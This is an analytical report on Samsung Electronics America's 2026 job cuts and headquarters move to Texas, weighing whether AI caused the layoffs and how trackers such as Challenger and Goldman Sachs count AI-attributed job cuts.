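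Samsung Electronics invested 56.9 trillion won in buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace it would need about 35 years to spend 2,655 trillion won, so that amount must cover a long period, a sharp increase in spending or more than one company.

Samsung was due to start building a complex for advanced chips in Yongin, South Korea, in October 2026, at a cost of about 360 trillion won, according to a news item published alongside Song's article. It is unclear whether the complex was part of the June plan.

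Samsung's spending so far is better evidence of its priorities. Chips received 52.8 trillion of the 56.9 trillion won, or about 93%. That fits the SEA employee's impression that the company was concentrating its resources on chips, but it doesn't show that Samsung needed savings from SEA to pay for its chip spending.

If SEA eliminated 469 jobs, the upper limit for outright dismissals in New Jersey and Plano, and each job cost $150,000 a year, it would save about $70 million a year, or 94 billion won at the late-October exchange rate. The chip division made that much profit about every two hours in the third quarter.

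### What the accounts can show about motive

The same savings matter more to the consumer division, where they equal about 24 billion won a quarter, or 3% of its third-quarter loss. They would not make the division profitable, but managers trying to reduce a loss usually look for many savings of this size. Because Samsung keeps separate accounts for the two divisions, those managers could face pressure to cut costs even while the group made record profits.

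They and their staff also have a financial reason to care about the division's own results. Song reported that bonuses depend on how each division performs, and that the largest union in the consumer division planned a rally in August over the pay gap with chip workers.

Samsung's public statements fit this explanation. In its second-quarter release, the company promised "efficiency initiatives" in the phone business to offset rising costs. Money Today reported that the initiatives would cover purchasing, development and sales, and sales is SEA's main job. But Samsung did not mention SEA or job cuts in the release, and it came out a month after the notices.

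On its first-quarter earnings call, about a month before SEA announced the move to Texas, Samsung warned that memory would become more expensive and that a fall in profitability was unavoidable, according to Digital Today. Samsung therefore expected the problem when it announced its plans, even though phones had not yet made a loss. This helps explain why a company that had chosen new offices in New Jersey in 2024 might want a cheaper arrangement in 2026.

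The losses of 2026 may have made SEA's job cuts larger or faster without being the only reason for them, since SEA was evidently willing to cut staff in good years too. It gave notice for 125 New Jersey jobs in September 2024, when the phone business was doing well enough to pay bonuses of 44% to 50% of annual salary for 2023 and 2024. Whether pressure from memory prices makes the 2026 cuts AI-related depends partly on how "AI-related" is defined.

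Samsung reports its earnings by type of product and does not publish a profit figure for SEA or the savings it expected from moving to Plano or reducing its staff. Its earnings releases include few details about the American market, but Samsung did attribute a weaker third quarter for network equipment partly to lower sales in North America. SEA's network business is in Plano, but the dismissals there came before that quarter began or very early in it.

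Even a published profit for SEA would be hard to interpret, because SEA sells products made by other parts of Samsung and its profit depends on what they charge it. If the parent charged SEA $20 less for each phone, SEA's profit would rise even if its sales and staff costs stayed the same. Internal budgets for the move, showing the expected cost of severance and the number of jobs to be cut, would be much better evidence of why Samsung made the cuts.

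## What AI had to do with the cuts

Writers who linked SEA's job cuts to AI meant different things. AI systems might now do the work of the people SEA dismissed. Samsung might have moved money from its consumer staff to AI chips. Demand from AI data centres might have raised the consumer business's costs until its managers cut jobs. Or somebody might have labelled an ordinary reorganisation "AI". More than one of these explanations can be true. There is strong evidence that AI demand raised costs, but the reporting on the cuts gives little reason to think that AI took over anyone's work.

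### Where the phrase "AI-driven growth" came from

*Samsung Relocates US Headquarters, Cuts Consumer Jobs*, an undated article from the commercial property newsletter CRE Daily, uses the phrase "shift toward AI-driven growth" without attributing it to Samsung or anyone else. The article credits other points to Reuters and the investment site Seeking Alpha, and mentions unnamed "industry analysts" who saw resources shifting to AI and chipmaking. It supports the phrase mainly by contrasting a booming chip division with a phone business heading for a loss. That contrast was real, but it doesn't explain how dismissing sales staff would help Samsung sell more memory chips.

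In its July statements, as Reuters reported them, Samsung mentioned AI only when it described the "ecosystem" in Texas. That is a reason to choose a location, but it has no obvious connection with dismissing people, especially those who already worked in Plano. In June, the Texas radio station Houston Majic reported that Samsung wanted to position the organisation for long-term growth.

Much of the other AI wording probably comes from the second Reuters report of 19 July. In it, Reuters wrote that AI demand was lifting Samsung's chip profits and that the AI boom had raised chip costs for its consumer products. Reuters also made its own comparison between Samsung and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which had cut jobs "while redirecting spending toward AI infrastructure".

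Other outlets made the wording stronger as they reused it. The headline of Allwork.Space's *Samsung Lays Off U.S. Workers During Headquarters Move* (2026) includes the words "Redirecting Resources Toward AI Chips", which combine two parts of the Reuters text. Reuters used "redirecting" to describe Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and "resources" in the passage about SEA workers' fears. Outlook Business' *Samsung Shakes Up US Operations With Job Cuts and Texas HQ Move* described an "AI-driven shift in business priorities". Samsung had mentioned "key business priorities" without linking them to AI.

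An article on the trading platform Webull described the cuts as part of a pattern of firms redirecting spending toward "automation and AI infrastructure". Reuters had not mentioned automation, which would be a different reason for cutting staff. A company may cut staff to help pay for data centres, or because automation means it no longer needs them.

### Whether AI took over the work

The relocation offers are the best evidence against automation as the cause of the cuts. SEA would have had no reason to offer someone the same job in Texas if it had automated that job. Automation could therefore explain at most the 469 or so outright dismissals that SEA may have made at its two offices.

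Automation is a possible reason those people lost their jobs. Samsung said the changes might include "certain functions that are optimized", which could mean using software, merging teams or stopping some activity. But Reuters did not report that any AI system had taken over work at SEA, and the worker who described the Plano dismissals did not blame one in the account Reuters published.

SEA does have the kind of jobs AI seems to be affecting. The cuts reached sales, marketing and other corporate teams, according to CRE Daily. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists saw AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

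SEA probably uses AI in some form. Lichtenberg, citing Census Bureau survey data, reported that a quarter of US business establishments used AI in late 2026, and that more than half of those with over 250 employees expected to use it within six months. But a company's use of AI is weak evidence that it has replaced people with AI. A marketing team might use AI to draft advertisements and still need the same number of people to plan campaigns and deal with retailers.

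The timing of the cuts gives a little more support to the idea that automation contributed to them. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a finding by Goldman's Joseph Briggs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Samsung's consumer business was in a downturn in mid-2026, so its managers might have used the layoffs to remove jobs that software had already made less necessary.

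SEA's later hiring would help test whether AI replaced the dismissed workers. If SEA advertised the same jobs in Plano soon after the cuts, AI was probably not doing the work. If the jobs stayed unfilled while sales grew and SEA spent more on software for the same tasks, automation would be a more likely explanation. Unfilled jobs alone would be weak evidence, because combining two offices also removes duplicate jobs.

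### Whether Samsung moved money from SEA to AI chips

Samsung announced plans in June to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in new chip plants, Reuters reported, and SEA sent its notices at the end of that month. Readers might infer from the timing that one business was paying for the other.

The amounts make this unlikely. The chip division made an operating profit of 53.7 trillion won in the first quarter, according to the Webull article. With the second and third quarters added, the total was about 249 trillion won, nearly five times what Samsung invested in chips over the same period. Operating profit is not the same as cash, and the division has to pay tax, but it plainly did not need the money saved on SEA's payroll.

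Money moved from Samsung's phone business to its chip business through the price of memory, but that would have happened even if Samsung Electronics America had kept all its staff.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible, which is that Samsung's leaders may have been less willing to support a large American sales office when chips offered much better returns. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoffs, made a similar argument about employers in general in April. He said that even if AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles", Lichtenberg reported. Samsung had enough money for both chips and the sales office, so favoring chips would have been a matter of priorities.

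### Whether AI demand squeezed the consumer business

There is good evidence that AI data centres compete with phone makers for memory, and that Samsung's phone business began losing money as memory prices soared. TechSpot (2026) noted that a loss was likely despite strong sales of the Galaxy S26, Samsung's main phone that year, which makes higher costs a better explanation for the loss than weak demand.

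Hess instead attributed the cuts to a challenging market and did not specifically blame AI. The two explanations overlap, because expensive memory was a major reason the market was challenging. But Samsung would have faced competition and weak demand for televisions even without the AI boom.

The link between the losses and SEA's job cuts is less certain. Before it announced the move, Samsung expected memory costs to hurt its profits, and it later promised efficiency measures in sales, so the timing is consistent with a link. But Samsung does not appear to have said publicly that memory prices led to dismissals at SEA.

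The Next Web wrote that the cuts were "tied to a move rather than a downturn". The move can explain why SEA needed to end hundreds of jobs in New Jersey, but not why it reportedly dismissed people in Plano, the site of its new headquarters. Combining the offices might have made some Plano jobs redundant, but pressure to save money would have given the division more reason to cut them. Higher memory costs therefore probably contributed to the cuts, although SEA might have moved and dismissed some people anyway.

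Whether this was an AI layoff depends partly on the definition. The AI boom made memory more expensive, and without it SEA might have kept more people. But a fire at a large memory factory could also have raised prices and led to the same cuts. When people say AI replaced workers, they usually mean that it took over their work, not that it raised the price of a component.

### Whether AI was only a label

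Samsung did not blame AI for the cuts, so it does not fit the accusation, often made by critics, that employers blame AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look forward-looking. Samsung also did not name any work it was redesigning. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argues that a plan that cannot name such work "looks a lot like plain cost cutting".

The AI label came mostly from the press. It is misleading where it implies that SEA cut staff to grow in AI, since SEA doesn't sell memory chips to data centres. "Ordinary reorganisation" fairly describes combining two offices and removing jobs, but it leaves out the memory costs that probably made the cuts more urgent. Trackers that sort thousands of layoffs into a few categories tend to lose these distinctions.

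### How trackers count AI layoffs

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers hire to help dismissed workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by reason. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023, according to its *Challenger Report* for May (2026). The count uses mass layoff data from state labour departments, according to the financial exchange operator CME Group (2026). CME Group advises caution, partly because the report does not separate cuts planned for the near future from later ones.

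Challenger records the reason an employer gives for each cut and, as Human Resources Director noted, does not independently measure the cause. Employers may exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or leave it out to avoid a public backlash.

In a similar count, Goldman Sachs economists Briggs and Sarah Dong found 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. According to Lichtenberg, the count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI. It excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave.

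Challenger's total for roughly the same period was about 193,000. This is the total since 2023 in CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's figures, minus November's AI cuts. It is close to Goldman's total, but both depend on what employers say, so they could share the same errors. Faisal (2026) also noted in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that Goldman had not shown how it counts.

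### What the counts showed in late 2026

The table shows how Challenger's AI count changed during 2026. The figures come from the May report, Human Resources Director, CFi.CN and the November report by Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Some rows show the difference between two running totals.

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January to April | 49,135 | 16% |
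| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 32% |
| August to October | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| January to November | 142,393 | 21% |

Employers attributed only 1,265 job cuts to AI in October, the lowest monthly count of the year, and more than 16 times as many in November. AI's ability to do people's jobs cannot have risen and fallen this much within a year. The swings more likely reflect a few large announcements and changes in the reasons employers chose to give.

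Much of the November figure may come from one company. Procter & Gamble said that month that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, Blumenfeld reported. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, led all states with 15,790. Blumenfeld does not give a number for the company. But if Challenger counted the whole plan at once and attributed it to AI, jobs that will disappear over several years could make up much of one month's total.

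Even so, employers are citing AI more often. Job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026 were 160% higher than a year earlier, according to CFi.CN, while announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41%. The overall total fell partly because federal job cuts were unusually large in 2025. Andy Challenger said of the November figures that AI "was back in a big way" and that consumer products makers and insurers were now citing it (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026).

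Employers still attributed more cuts to market and economic conditions than to AI, with 130,531 compared with about 121,400 in 2026 through the end of October. In November they blamed economic conditions for a third of cuts. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Goldman considered the wave delayed and expected another year of little hiring or firing.

### How a tracker would classify Samsung's cuts

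Under Goldman's rule, SEA's cuts should not count, because Samsung did not name AI as the reason for them. Challenger lists closings and restructuring separately from AI. SEA was leaving an office and carrying out a reduction in force, so either category would fit. A tracker that gave more weight to the consumer division's losses might choose market and economic conditions. It is unclear which reason Challenger used, or whether it counted SEA's cuts at all.

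None of these categories would capture the effect of memory prices. If Challenger listed the cuts under "restructuring", its data would not show AI's indirect part in them. If it listed them under "AI", many readers would assume that software had replaced hundreds of people, and there is no good evidence for that. A system that records only one reason for job cuts will be misleading when AI demand raises an employer's costs.

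New Jersey's list of layoff notices gives no cause, so a tracker deciding whether to attribute Samsung's cuts to AI would have to rely on company statements or press coverage. Samsung's July statement mentions AI in the sentence about Texas. A person would probably disregard that mention, but an automated search might treat it as evidence that AI caused the cuts. Several headlines about the cuts would point towards the same mistake.

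The number could also be wrong. A tracker that copied 739 from the state notice would include people who were offered relocation and might miss the dismissals in Plano.

Misclassifying SEA's 739 roles would barely affect the national total, since they equal about 3% of the cuts that employers attributed to AI in June and July. But they would have increased October's much smaller AI count by 58%, so in a quiet month, one misclassified mid-sized employer could be mistaken for a national trend.

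### What employment data add

Economists can avoid some of these problems by measuring employment instead of relying on the reasons employers give for job cuts. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it helped create. This is about nine times the number of AI layoffs Goldman counted in October. The figures cover different months, but a gap is expected because the modelled estimate can include jobs that employers never filled.

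Goldman also found that, outside manufacturing, the parts of the economy that had adopted more AI had weaker job growth and higher unemployment, and it called the relationship statistically significant. This alone does not prove that AI was the cause. Technology firms, for example, adopted AI early but also hired heavily during the pandemic, so some might have cut staff anyway.

An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do much of the work was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, Faisal reported. The effect is large but concerns a small part of the workforce, and employers can produce it by hiring fewer graduates without laying anyone off.

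Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman research from the same month that found the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". In a late October memo, Goldman reported that the effects had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that her firm was not seeing AI replace workers in large numbers. These findings are compatible because AI could sharply reduce hiring for some jobs without causing mass layoffs.

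Some research also casts doubt on how much labour AI saves. Wilkins reported that the workplace analytics company ActivTrak found that people who used AI at work worked 90 minutes more per day than those who did not. The comparison does not show that AI caused the longer hours, because people with heavy workloads may be more likely to use it.

The cuts at SEA only partly fit the pattern in these studies. Marketing and customer service are among the affected fields. But the clearest evidence of harm from AI concerns young workers, and the people who posted on LinkedIn about leaving SEA included senior sales and marketing staff. This is only weak evidence against automation as the explanation, because senior people may be more likely to announce a departure online. Even a strong national pattern could not establish why one employer dismissed a few hundred people.

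### The comparison with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta

Reuters' comparison of Samsung with Microsoft, Amazon and Meta holds in one respect, since all four companies cut jobs while investing heavily in AI-related equipment. Samsung's record profits meant it could have afforded to keep the staff. Workers outside its favoured businesses may have had much the same experience as their counterparts at the other companies.

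But Samsung earns money from the AI boom by selling memory. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta buy equipment for AI data centres, which leaves them less money for staff. Companies around the world were on course to invest more than $1 trillion in AI in 2026, according to Lichtenberg, and some of that money pays for memory. Samsung therefore had much less need than its customers to choose between spending on AI and paying staff.

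Spending by Microsoft, Amazon and Meta may have contributed to SEA's problems and therefore to Samsung's cuts, a possible link that the word "mirror" in the Reuters report does not convey. TechSpot described the largest data-centre operators as buying almost every advanced chip they could get, and this demand helped raise the price of memory for phones.

Other employers have openly linked job cuts to AI. The technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian all announced large layoffs in 2026 for reasons related to AI, and the insurer Allstate planned to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency programme, according to CFi.CN. Procter & Gamble is perhaps the most useful comparison because it also sells consumer products. It said which part of its workforce would shrink, named automation as the means and set a date of 2030. Samsung gave none of these details about SEA.
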